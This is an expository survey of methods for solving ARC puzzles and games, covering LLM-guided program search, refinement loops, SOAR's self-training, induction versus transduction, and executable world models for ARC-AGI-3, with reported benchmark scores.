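In 2024, Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, in *HYSYNTH*, applied this idea to small special-purpose languages. GPT-4o writes 100 programs for each task. The system counts how often each operation appears and gives operation $R$ the probability

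$$p(R) = \frac{\text{count}(R) + 1}{\sum_{R'} \left(\text{count}(R') + 1\right)}$$

where the sum covers all the operations that could fill the same place in a program. If four operations have counts of 9, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 10/14, 2/14, 1/14 and 1/14. Each operation then gets a cost of $-\log p(R)$, and the software builds programs in order of total cost, starting with the cheapest. Adding 1 to every count keeps unused operations available.

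In one ARC puzzle, grey objects take the colour of a neighbouring single cell. None of GPT-4o's ten programs was correct, but nearly all of them used the operations for finding neighbours and copying colours. HYSYNTH used these programs to guide its search, which reduced the number of programs it had to build from about 450,000 to 220,000. Across 299 tasks involving ARC puzzles, text and tables of numbers, HYSYNTH solved 58%, compared with 40% for the same search without guidance and 6% for GPT-4o's programs alone.

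The counts ignore where in a program an operation belongs. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) keeps this information. If every suggested program adds a full stop as its last step, that is a reason to use this step last, but not earlier. For each gap in an unfinished program, Narcissus looks for suggestions with the same operations leading up to that gap and measures how many continue in the same way. It also favours fragments that recur across the suggestions, and programs about as long as the suggested ones. Every operation gets a minimum score, so bad suggestions can delay a solution but don't rule it out.

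Narcissus solved 40 of 100 ARC tasks. The language model's own programs solved 13, and search guided only by counts solved 10 to 12. Hinnerichs and colleagues define a solution as a program that fits all the examples, so some of the 40 solutions may fit the examples but still be wrong. The search could also test up to a million programs per task, far more than the model wrote.

Asking the model to revise its failed programs helped much less on a set of 160 ARC puzzles about objects, where it raised the number solved only from seven to eight. The model had to write programs in a special-purpose language that it had rarely seen in training, and many of its attempts broke the language's rules. Revision works better in Python, which models write well. A guided search avoids this weakness, but someone must first design a language that can express the solutions.

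### Refinement loops around commercial models

In their report on the 2025 ARC competition, Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the year's central theme. They define it as a process that uses feedback to repeatedly turn one program, or one version of a model, into a slightly better one. Berman's system fits this definition because, for each task, it repeatedly generates many candidates and verifies them to get feedback.

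The definition also covers methods that don't write out a program. Some systems adjust a neural network's weights until it reproduces a puzzle's examples, treating the weights as the program. CompressARC, for instance, trains a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. These methods compare predictions with observations, but they don't produce an explicit rule that someone could read or test separately.

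The clearest evidence on commercial models comes from a harness by the company Poetiq, which ARC Prize verified on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone, at $0.81 per task, and 54% with the harness, at $31 per task. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. Without the harness, that model scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025).

The harness raised Gemini's score by 23 points and its cost per task about 38-fold. Extra computation can therefore improve a strong model's results considerably, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from feedback because the comparison didn't include spending $31 per task on independent attempts. Chollet and colleagues add that refinement helps only if the model already knows enough about the type of problem. They expected AI companies to build general forms of these loops into their products.

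### DreamCoder: learning while asleep

A search is limited by what its model is likely to write, however long it runs. Training the model on the results can change what it is likely to write. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which predates the use of large language models for these puzzles, learned to write programs this way, in a repeating cycle of one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases.

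In its wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks. In its abstraction sleep phase, it finds fragments that several solutions share and adds them to its programming language as new operations. In its dreaming sleep phase, it trains a neural network to predict which operations a task will need, which speeds up the next search. The network trains on "replays" of solved tasks and on "fantasies", which are new tasks with known solutions that DreamCoder creates by generating random programs and running them.

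In one run, DreamCoder learned an operation that finds the $n$th largest number in a list. It could then sort a list with a program of five function calls. The same program needs 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a blind search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted DreamCoder to ARC and solved three times as many tasks as an earlier adaptation, but they first had to design a suitable language.

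### SOAR: training the proposer and the reviser

Pourcel and colleagues' system, SOAR, trains a language model that writes Python, so it doesn't need a special language. Each round begins with a search on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, the model writes 3,000 new programs and then 3,000 revisions, using REx to choose which programs to revise. Weighted voting then selects the two test outputs to submit.

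Most of these programs are wrong, and for many tasks all of them are. SOAR can still learn from them through hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed program as the correct answer to a different task. Suppose a puzzle contains the pairs [4, 7, 1] → [7] and [2, 9, 3] → [9], and the model writes a program that returns the first number. The program fails, but it solves a puzzle with the pairs [4, 7, 1] → [4] and [2, 9, 3] → [2]. SOAR creates that puzzle by running the program on the original inputs, much as DreamCoder creates its fantasies.

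SOAR then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. To improve proposing, it uses up to 50 relabelled programs per task, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate. To improve revising, it uses up to 50 cases per task in which a revision turned a wrong program into a correct one, chosen so that the wrong programs include both near misses and complete failures. The improved model carries out the next search, which provides more training data.

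After four rounds, SOAR adapts to the tasks in the evaluation set without using their answers. It searches for programs, favours those that fit the examples, relabels them and fine-tunes the model again. This stage trains only the proposer and lasts two rounds.

Pourcel and colleagues tested SOAR with four Qwen models, ranging from 7 billion (7B) to 72 billion parameters, and with Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion. The table shows the percentage of the 400 public evaluation tasks that each model solved:

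| Model | 6,000 new programs, no training | 3,000 new programs and 3,000 revisions, no training | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two more rounds on the evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.6 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 12.9 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 18.5 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
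| Mistral Large 2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Even before training, every model did better when half of the programs it generated were revisions rather than new programs. The published figures show a clear benefit even for the 7B and 14B models, although Trelis recalls Pourcel saying that revision required models larger than 14B. The comparison holds the number of programs equal, but revision takes more computation because its prompts are longer.

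Training a model on its own attempts added 2 to 9 points. For four of the five models, the largest improvement came from training on attempts by all five. The small models therefore learned partly from programs that larger ones had written. The combined data also covered more rounds, so other models' programs may not account for the whole difference. The final two rounds added another 3 to 5 points.

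The gains were larger on the training tasks, where four rounds added 27 points for the 7B model, 24 for the 14B, 20 for the 32B, 19 for the 72B and 22 for Mistral. But these tasks had supplied the training data, so they are a weaker test. Smaller models improved most in the early rounds, and progress tended to slow later.

Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. Pourcel and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model 12,600 attempts per task, to match the total computation used by one round of SOAR, and it still did much worse. Its score stopped rising after about 5,200 attempts.

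Combining the programs of all five trained models raised the score to 52%. At least one program produced the right answer for 57.25% of the tasks, so voting missed some correct answers that the search had found. With one program per task, o3-mini solved 33% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25%. SOAR made small open models competitive with these stronger ones, but it needed thousands of programs per task.

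### Which part of the training helped

To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, Pourcel and colleagues combined different versions of the 14B model. The table gives the percentage of training tasks solved:

| Proposer's training | Reviser's training | After 3,000 new programs | After 3,000 revisions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.7 | 34.8 |
| None | Proposing | 29.7 | 32.9 |
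| None | Revising | 29.7 | 42.9 |
| Proposing | None | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Proposing | Revising | 36.5 | 43.9 |
| Both | Both | 39.8 | 44.4 |

Learning to revise made the biggest difference, adding 8 points even with an untrained proposer. Training one model for both jobs added only 1.5 more. A model trained only to revise was also better at proposing than one trained only to propose, solving 39.2% of the tasks with new programs alone. Training only on proposing made the model slightly worse at revising. Learning to revise may improve proposing because repairs teach the model how a program's errors relate to its code, which also helps it avoid those errors.

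The evidence for relabelling is weaker. In a separate comparison, the 14B model solved 29.3% of the training tasks without fine-tuning and 34.7% after training only on correct programs. Relabelling the best and worst programs raised this to 36.5%, but relabelling only the best gave 34.3%, and relabelling a random selection gave 32.4%. Training on correct programs alone therefore gave most of the gain, and relabelling poorly chosen failed programs could reduce it.

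### Extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2

In 2025, Trelis tried to make SOAR work on ARC-AGI-2. The best attempt used SOAR's own 14B model and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to two of its 120 tasks. Because competition rules allowed only 12 hours on modest hardware, the attempt was limited to 64 new programs and 32 revisions per task. SOAR had used 6,000 programs per task, so the low score partly reflects a much smaller search.

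Other results suggest that a larger budget alone would not have been enough. The stronger models Trelis used to collect training data produced fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. Revision never beat writing the same number of new programs. Trelis also tried training on different mixtures of correct programs and relabelled failures, but the results were too noisy to show which mixture was best. The failed programs rarely described anything like a real ARC puzzle, so relabelling them may have taught the model little about harder rules. Trelis did not try reinforcement learning, which some 2026 competition systems used.

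Trelis also argues that SOAR's published graphs make the final training on the evaluation tasks look more effective than it is. With 32 programs per task, Mistral's score rises from 26% to about 41% after one round of this training. But the training data came from 6,000 attempts at the same tasks, so the search had often already found the correct programs, and training made the model more likely to write them again. The comparison at full budget, where two rounds added 3 to 5 points, better measures what this stage contributes. On ARC-AGI-2, the initial search found so few correct programs that the model had little to learn from.

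## Static puzzles: writing a program against predicting the answer

Hypothesis Search, SOAR and Berman's systems all state a rule and then apply it. A neural network can instead output the answer grid directly. Published scores rarely show which approach is better, because the systems also differ in model, training data and computing budget. In 2024, Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by training two models on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict grids.

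### Two models trained on the same puzzles

Both models started as Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. ARC has too few puzzles to train on, so Li and colleagues made more. They first wrote solutions to 100 of the public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Each solution, called a seed, contains an English description of the puzzle, a Python function that turns an input grid into the output, and a second function that randomly generates new input grids. The second function is necessary because most rules make sense only on certain grids. For example, a rule about extending a line until it hits a wall needs grids with lines and walls.

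Other language models then recombined the seeds. One read several descriptions and wrote a new one. Another, given the code of seeds with similar descriptions, wrote the two functions for it. Running the functions produced the grids. This process produced 100,000 puzzles from 100 seeds, each with a program that solves it.

The inductive model $i$ learned to write the program $f$, and the transductive model $t$ learned to write the answer $y_{\text{test}}$. Training minimised these two averages over the collection of puzzles:

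$$\text{Induction: } \mathbb{E}\left[-\log i(f \mid x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})\right]$$

$$\text{Transduction: } \mathbb{E}\left[-\log t(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})\right]$$

Both models receive the same examples and the same new input, and only the target differs. On a new puzzle, the transductive model outputs the grids to which it assigns the highest probability. The inductive model writes 2,048 programs, and an interpreter discards those that fail an example. The remaining programs produce the answers.

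### Each model solves different puzzles

Li and colleagues tested the models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per task. They also tried combining the two methods, using the programs if any fit the examples and the direct prediction otherwise.

| Model that wrote the puzzle descriptions | Induction | Transduction | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
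| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

Neither writing a program (induction) nor predicting the answer (transduction) is clearly better. Richer puzzle descriptions from GPT-4 added almost eight points to induction and less than two to transduction, which moved induction from behind to ahead.

The combination does well because the two models solve different puzzles. It can solve a puzzle only if at least one of the models does. In the first row, the models' separate scores total 24.57% and the combination scored 19.50%, so at most about 5% of the puzzles were solved by both models. In both rows, each model solved more puzzles that the other missed than puzzles that the other also solved.

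Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many models for each method, writing a program and predicting the answer directly, from different random starting points. Models that used the same method tended to solve the same puzzles, while models that used different methods did not, which shows that some puzzles suit programs and others suit direct prediction.

Results on ConceptARC, which groups its puzzles by concept, suggest why. Programs did best on concepts such as counting, which takes a line or two of Python. Direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Programs also have an advantage when a puzzle combines several concepts, since code can chain operations. Each ConceptARC puzzle uses a single concept, and direct prediction did particularly well on these puzzles.

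The models also struggle with different tasks than people do. When Li and colleagues sorted the ARC tasks into five groups by human accuracy, all their models beat people on the hardest group and did worse than people on the easiest. Some rules are simple to write in Python but hard for a person to see, while others are obvious to people because they draw on knowledge that the generated training programs didn't contain.

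An earlier comparison using RobustFill, a text-editing system, found that induction worked better. Li and colleagues used a wider range of rules, which may explain the different result. They also point out that in theory the two approaches shouldn't differ this much, because a network that predicts grids could learn to imitate the effect of any program if it had unlimited training puzzles. The difference they found therefore applies to models of limited size and training, and could shrink as models improve.

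### Larger training sets and larger searches

Li and colleagues wrote 60 more seeds for training puzzles that were still difficult for their models, and generated 200,000 puzzles from the full set of 160 seeds. They then assembled about 400,000 puzzles from all their sources. A quarter of these had no programs attached, so only the transductive model could use that quarter, which makes the comparison at 200,000 puzzles fairer.

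Each approach also got its own improvements. The inductive model wrote 10,000 or 20,000 programs per task, and a majority vote among those that passed decided the answer. The transductive model was fine-tuned on each new puzzle's examples before answering it, which is called test-time training. In the largest experiment, it also predicted answers for several altered versions of each puzzle and chose the one that was most probable across them, a step called reranking.

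| Method | 200,000 puzzles | 400,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 30.50% | 38.00% |
| Transduction | 19.25% | 29.125% |
| Transduction with test-time training | 29.75% | 39.25% |
| Transduction with test-time training and reranking | not reported | 43.00% |
| Best combination | 43.25% | 56.75% |

The average person scores 60.2% on these tasks, and the best person 97.8%. In the largest experiment, induction solved 152 of the 400 tasks, transduction 172 and the combination 227. Both models solved at most 97 of the same tasks, so at least 55 were solved only by induction and at least 75 only by transduction. The overlap may be larger than in the small experiment, but each approach still solves many tasks that the other doesn't.

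The two models were trained similarly but used different amounts of computation at test time. Writing 20,000 programs for one puzzle takes a lot of computation, and the full system was too slow for the official competition. Li and colleagues instead entered a reduced version with a few hundred programs per task and no test-time training. On the private tasks, induction scored 4%, transduction 18% and the combination 19%. With this model, writing programs was worthwhile only when the search was very large.

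Another team, led by Ekin Akyürek, later improved the test-time training of Li and colleagues' transductive model and combined it with their inductive model, reaching 61.9%. Without either model, Akyürek's system scored 47.1%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that test-time training can't fully replace program synthesis. But the difference probably overstates how much the programs contributed, since the lower score also leaves out the transductive model.

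### ARC-AGI-2 in 2025

Direct prediction won the 2025 competition on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. According to Chollet and colleagues, the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per task. The team fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on many synthetic puzzles and used test-time training, building on the winning entry from 2024. The next two teams, with 16.53% and 12.64%, also used neural networks that predicted the grids. Trelis, who wrote Python programs under the same competition's limits, scored only 1.67% on the semi-private set.

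Writing programs worked much better with stronger models. Poetiq's harness has the model write code for each puzzle, run it, check the result and fix the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company later reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at less than $8 per task. Public tasks are weaker evidence than hidden ones, but that alone can't explain a difference as large as the one between 1.67% and 75%.

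Some systems use both approaches. In July 2026, *ARCANA* reported 32.5% on the semi-private set at $0.16 per task. One of its agents describes the objects in the grids, another proposes programs, a third runs them, and a fourth revises them after failures. The system also uses test-time training, which together with revision added more than 18 points. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) generates candidate answers separately from text, images and code, and has another model judge them. A judge can compare a direct prediction with a program's output, which you can't do by running the program on the examples.

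### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

ARC Prize made 2026 the last year of its ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the target as 85% on the private set within the computing time limits. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed this target in the 4 December results. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline.

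Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which covers both program writing and direct prediction. Chen's score shows how well an offline system can do on hidden puzzles, but it isn't evidence that either approach is better.

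The role of programs is clearer in Frieder's system, whose agents write and test programs for each puzzle. It scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which, despite its name, shows results on the hidden semi-private tasks. Trelis scored 1.67% on the same tasks, so within a year offline program writing went from solving almost none of them to solving most of them.

Frieder's language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was far larger than Trelis's. It is an open model with 176 billion parameters, which take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder ran it on four L4 graphics processors with a total of 96 gigabytes of memory. To make it fit, Frieder removed some of the model's experts, sections of the network that each handle only part of the text, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. The compressed model then received further training to imitate the original.

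The agents also had to work quickly, because the run could last at most twelve hours and covered 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each. Agents that test programs stop often to run code, and in a simple setup the model has to reprocess the conversation each time it resumes. Frieder's software avoids this by keeping each session's state between interruptions, and it moves part of that state out of the graphics processors' memory. A small extra model predicts the next few tokens, which the main model can check faster than it could generate them.

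Frieder also recorded complete runs of the agents and used them for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. One of the submissions chosen for ARC-AGI-2 used a model trained this way.

In *No Silver Bullets*, Frieder attributes the high score to many complementary choices in design, training and computing, so program testing is only part of the explanation. The system does show that this approach can work in a few minutes per puzzle with a strong enough model, whereas Li and colleagues' smaller model needed thousands of programs.

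Frieder used the same model and agent software for the games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent saves reusable scripts and notes on the rules in files, which preserve its findings when the conversation grows too long for the model. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games or give it a learned strategy for exploring, so all its information about a particular game comes from the current conversation and these files. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours.

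Commercial models now do even better on ARC-AGI-2, usually without an interpreter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A harness could add at most about four points to GPT-6.2's score, whereas Poetiq's added 23 to Gemini 3 Pro's in 2025.

A strong model can solve these puzzles without writing and running a program, though it may still be proposing and checking rules in its reasoning. Li and colleagues' transductive model output the grid without any reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about a model that can reason first.

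### Solvers without a language model

Other researchers have tried to find out how far a solver can get without a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduced AlexNot, a system that also writes programs but contains no neural network. It evolves a population of programs and favours those that compress the puzzle's grids most, which means short programs that make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising steps, much as Halle's preliminary analysis narrowed the search for phonemes. Because the system keeps many programs, it also estimates the probability of each possible answer.

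AlexNot solved 16 of ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation tasks, or 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035, less than one five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three teams in 2025, but those teams were scored on private tasks. Even so, blind search would probably have solved fewer than 16 tasks, because Chollet and colleagues chose them to resist it.

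AlexNot can process all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the allotted time for another solver. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The size of the improvement over NVARC alone is uncertain because NVIDIA describes NVARC's 24.03% as a public leaderboard score, while Chollet and colleagues list it as the private score. If the private label is right, the two figures come from different tasks. An improvement would fit Li and colleagues' finding that programs and direct predictions solve different puzzles, though here the program writer shares no training with the network.

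Case and Danger also applied their method outside grids. A version called AlexNot-ODE recovers differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, from sparse and noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. These equations suit program search because they are short and make precise predictions. Li and colleagues expect their method to transfer to problems whose solutions people can write as code. Their most immediate examples are extracting information from web pages and reorganising data.

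Small neural networks predict the answer without ever stating a rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers in 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a provisional answer and a hidden working state. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working state several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the result to update the answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network revises its answer repeatedly, as program-writing systems do, but it has no separate check on whether a revision improved the answer.

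In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got similar results by training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learns from the public training puzzles and the examples in the evaluation puzzles, but it isn't shown the evaluation puzzles' answers. Each puzzle has its own set of learned numbers, which lets the network share what it learns across puzzles while distinguishing their rules. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

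By the end of 2026, a much larger network of this general type had done much better. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, about one fiftieth the size of NVARC's model, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It was also trained from scratch, so a solver can handle about a third of these puzzles without a pretrained language model. But this network is still far behind the offline systems that passed 85%.

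### How much depends on familiar material

In early 2026, Chollet and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't depend on whether a system writes programs. They argue that AI reasoning works reliably on a type of task if the model's training data covers the knowledge the task requires and there is a way to verify the answers. On this view, high ARC scores come partly from ARC-like material in the training data. The researchers also argue that people depend much less on such coverage.

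Hiding the test puzzles doesn't solve this problem, because the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones for practice to help. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting. Their main evidence is the ARC colour code in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. They acknowledge they can't measure how much this familiarity raises scores or tell whether the companies intended it.

Li and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence that practice matters. Scores kept rising as they generated more synthetic puzzles, but soon stopped rising as they added more seeds. They suggest that each seed introduces a few concepts, that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones, and that further gains then come from practice on new combinations.

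It is less clear that this counts against the models. Li and colleagues argue that their real training data is the 160 seeds, and that the 400,000 puzzles are more like imagined practice. ARC's designers also meant the public training tasks to teach every basic concept that the hidden tasks use. The hidden tasks should combine these concepts in new ways, but few combinations may be new to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of them.

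The 2026 competition fits part of the argument. Chollet and colleagues had predicted that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning score rose by 67 points within the year. Frieder's account largely describes such engineering. But the winning entry also started from a new language model, whose training may have included more material about ARC, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better methods.

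Systems trained from scratch are a harder case for the argument because they have no large body of pretraining text to draw on. AlexNot has no such training data, and Case and Danger wrote its knowledge of objects and patterns into the program. Counting this as coverage too would reduce the argument to the uncontroversial claim that a solver needs relevant knowledge from somewhere. The more interesting claim is that language models perform badly when their training doesn't cover a task.

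A test of that claim needs a format the models haven't practised. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, appeared in March 2026, it came closer to this than any new set of grid puzzles could. Many models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 do badly on it. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. This is what we would expect if Chollet and colleagues' argument is right, although the games also require exploration and planning, which grid puzzles don't test. The strongest models don't show the same gap. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scores 100%, and both do better there than on the grid puzzles. Either their training came to cover such games within months, or they can now work out rules that their training didn't cover.

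## Building an executable model of an unknown game

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with examples, whereas a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game starts with only an opening screen and has to act to learn more. The player must find out which coloured cells belong together as objects, how each action changes them, and what completes a level. Because extra actions lower the score, the player also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

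Many systems for these games have a language model write an executable world model, a program that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action. The agent can then try out moves in the program before making them in the game.

### A small invented game

Suppose a game takes place on a grid five cells wide and three cells high. A blue block starts at the left end of the middle row. The centre cell is grey, and the top right cell is green. The player has four keys, numbered 1 to 4, and no instructions.

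The agent presses key 4, and the blue block moves one cell to the right. It writes a world model with the rule "key 4 moves the block one cell to the right". This rule already assumes that the blue block is an object that moves, rather than a light that goes out in one cell and comes on in the next.

The program predicts that a second press will move the block to column 3, where the grey cell is, but the block stays in column 2. Key 4 may work only once, the block may be unable to go beyond column 2, or grey cells may be walls. All three rules fit both presses, so the agent needs an action for which they predict different results.

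It presses key 1, which moves the block to the top row, where there is no grey cell. Then it presses key 4 again. The block moves to column 3, and of the three rules only the wall rule still fits. That press also moved the block towards the green cell, so the test took no extra presses.

| Press | Key | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None yet | Middle row, column 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Middle row, column 3 | Middle row, column 2 |
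| 3 | 1 | None yet | Top row, column 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Top row, column 3 if grey cells are walls, otherwise column 2 | Top row, column 3 |
| 5 | 4 | Top row, column 4 | Top row, column 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Top row, column 5, level complete | Top row, column 5, level complete |

After hitting the wall, the agent might have changed its rule to "key 4 does nothing". That explains the second press but contradicts the first. To catch such errors, the agent runs all the recorded moves through the program after each revision, not just the move the program predicted wrongly.

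The agent must also guess the goal. It guesses that the level ends when the block reaches the green cell, and uses the program to search for a series of key presses that gets it there. A breadth-first search tries every key from the current position, then every key from each position it has reached, so the first route it finds is one of the shortest. Here it finds two more presses of key 4. The agent plays them in the real game and checks the program's prediction after each one. If the level had not ended when the block reached the green cell, the agent would have needed a new guess about the goal, but it could have kept its movement rules.

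The agent used six presses, and someone who knew the rules would have needed five. On later levels, the agent can use the same rules without testing them again. The search also becomes more useful as levels grow. There are about 17 million ways to press four keys twelve times, but a block on an 8-by-8 grid can be in at most 64 positions, so a search that skips positions it has already reached finishes almost immediately.

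The goal is still uncertain after the first level, because "reach the green cell" and "reach the top right corner" both fit. Only a level with the green cell somewhere else can distinguish them.

### Replaying the record

Replay verification is the step that caught the bad repair in the example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, define it precisely. Let $o_i$ be the observation before action $a_i$, and let $z_i$ be whatever information the program $P$ carries over from earlier moves. For each recorded action, the program predicts the next observation and updates its own information:

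$$(\hat{o}_{i+1},\, z_{i+1}) = P(z_i, o_i, a_i)$$

If $t$ is the number of recorded actions and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the record, the set of mismatches is

$$\mathcal{M}(P, \mathcal{H}_t) = \{\, i < t : \hat{o}_{i+1} \not\simeq o_{i+1} \,\}$$

where $\not\simeq$ means that the prediction disagrees with what the game showed, including whether the level ended. The program passes if this set is empty. If it isn't, the agent receives the failed moves with the predicted and actual results, much as a language model solving a grid puzzle receives its wrong outputs.

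The carried information $z_i$ matters because a screen doesn't always show the whole state of the game. In a game that scrolls, two places in the world can look identical on screen, yet the same key can have different effects in each. A verifier that checked each screen separately would report a false contradiction, so it has to start from the beginning of the level and keep track of the position in the world.

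Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe a hidden number in the public game TU93. A bar of 64 cells shrinks as the player uses up a budget of moves. If the budget is $M$, then after $n$ moves the bar has

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{64\,(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

lit cells. After one move it has 63, which fits every budget from 43 to 127. After two moves it has 61, which leaves only the budgets from 43 to 51. The true budget is 50. Programs with budgets of 43 and 51 would both pass replay at this point, although they disagree about when the player runs out of moves.

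Replay is most useful for protecting rules the agent has already worked out. In the public game AR25, the player moves shapes and mirror lines so that the shapes and their reflections cover a set of targets. Zeng and colleagues ran an agent on this game without the replay step. On the third level, the agent changed how its program identified the selected piece. The change helped on that level, but it reduced the number of first-level moves the program predicted correctly from all 16 recorded moves to one.

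As with the grid puzzles, a program can pass its tests against the observations and still be wrong. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, point out that passing doesn't guarantee the program is right about objects the agent has never visited. A program can also predict every movement correctly but have the wrong goal, since the record may contain no completed level to test the goal against.

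### World models before ARC-AGI-3

Researchers had language models writing world models before ARC-AGI-3 existed, but they gave those systems more information to start with. WorldCoder (2024) received a symbolic description of the scene, so it didn't have to find the objects. As it played, it wrote Python functions for how actions change the state and when rewards arrive, and it used REx to choose which version to revise. A program had to fit its past observations and also be optimistic, meaning it had to contain some route to a reward. The agent then tried that route, which either solved the task or produced a counterexample relevant to the goal.

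Code World Models, from the same year, started from recordings of earlier play. It searched over ways to write, improve and repair a program until the program reproduced the recordings, then used it for planning. Because the recordings were fixed, it didn't have to choose which experiments to run.

PoE-World (2025) also starts from a supplied description of the scene. It combines many small programs into one probabilistic prediction, which lets it handle random events and environments that aren't grids. TheoryCoder (2025) has the language model write the detailed rules in Python, but people supply the high-level steps that its planner uses. Its successor, TheoryCoder-2, learns these steps from experience.

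Lehmann and colleagues conclude from this line of work that programs can support sample-efficient control, meaning good play after little experience. PoE-World extended this to random environments with sparse data. Courtis and colleagues provide recent figures for WorldCoder on MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna writing the programs, WorldCoder mastered four of the six tasks after 11 episodes each. In its first episode on these tasks, it used 2.1 to 3.9 times as many actions as the shortest solution, but across all the episodes it solved, it used only 1.3 to 1.6 times as many. It therefore learned much of what it needed very early.

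WorldCoder couldn't go on to the sixth task because its planner failed to find a route to the reward in the fifth within 24 hours of computing time. Learning the rules from few examples doesn't help much if the agent can't use the resulting program to find a plan.

### A coding agent with a fixed routine

In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presented an agent that starts with much less. It sees the screen as a grid of characters and knows which actions it can take. Rodionov used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which reads, edits and runs files in a working folder. At the start of a game, the folder contains three program templates for Codex to complete and three helper programs that Rodionov wrote.

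| Program | Who writes it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Transition engine | Codex | Predicts how an action changes the state |
| State reader and renderer | Codex | Turns a screen into a state, and a state back into a screen |
| Planner | Codex | Searches for actions that complete the level |
| World-model verifier | Rodionov | Replays earlier moves and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones |
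| Planner verifier | Rodionov | Checks that the planner can complete solved levels inside the world model |
| Plan executor | Rodionov | Plays a plan in the real game and stops at the first mismatch |

The engine works with a state such as "block in column 2", but the game provides only a screen, so the renderer has to draw the state before the verifier can compare it exactly with the game's screen. The verifier therefore also tests how well the program reads and draws the screen.

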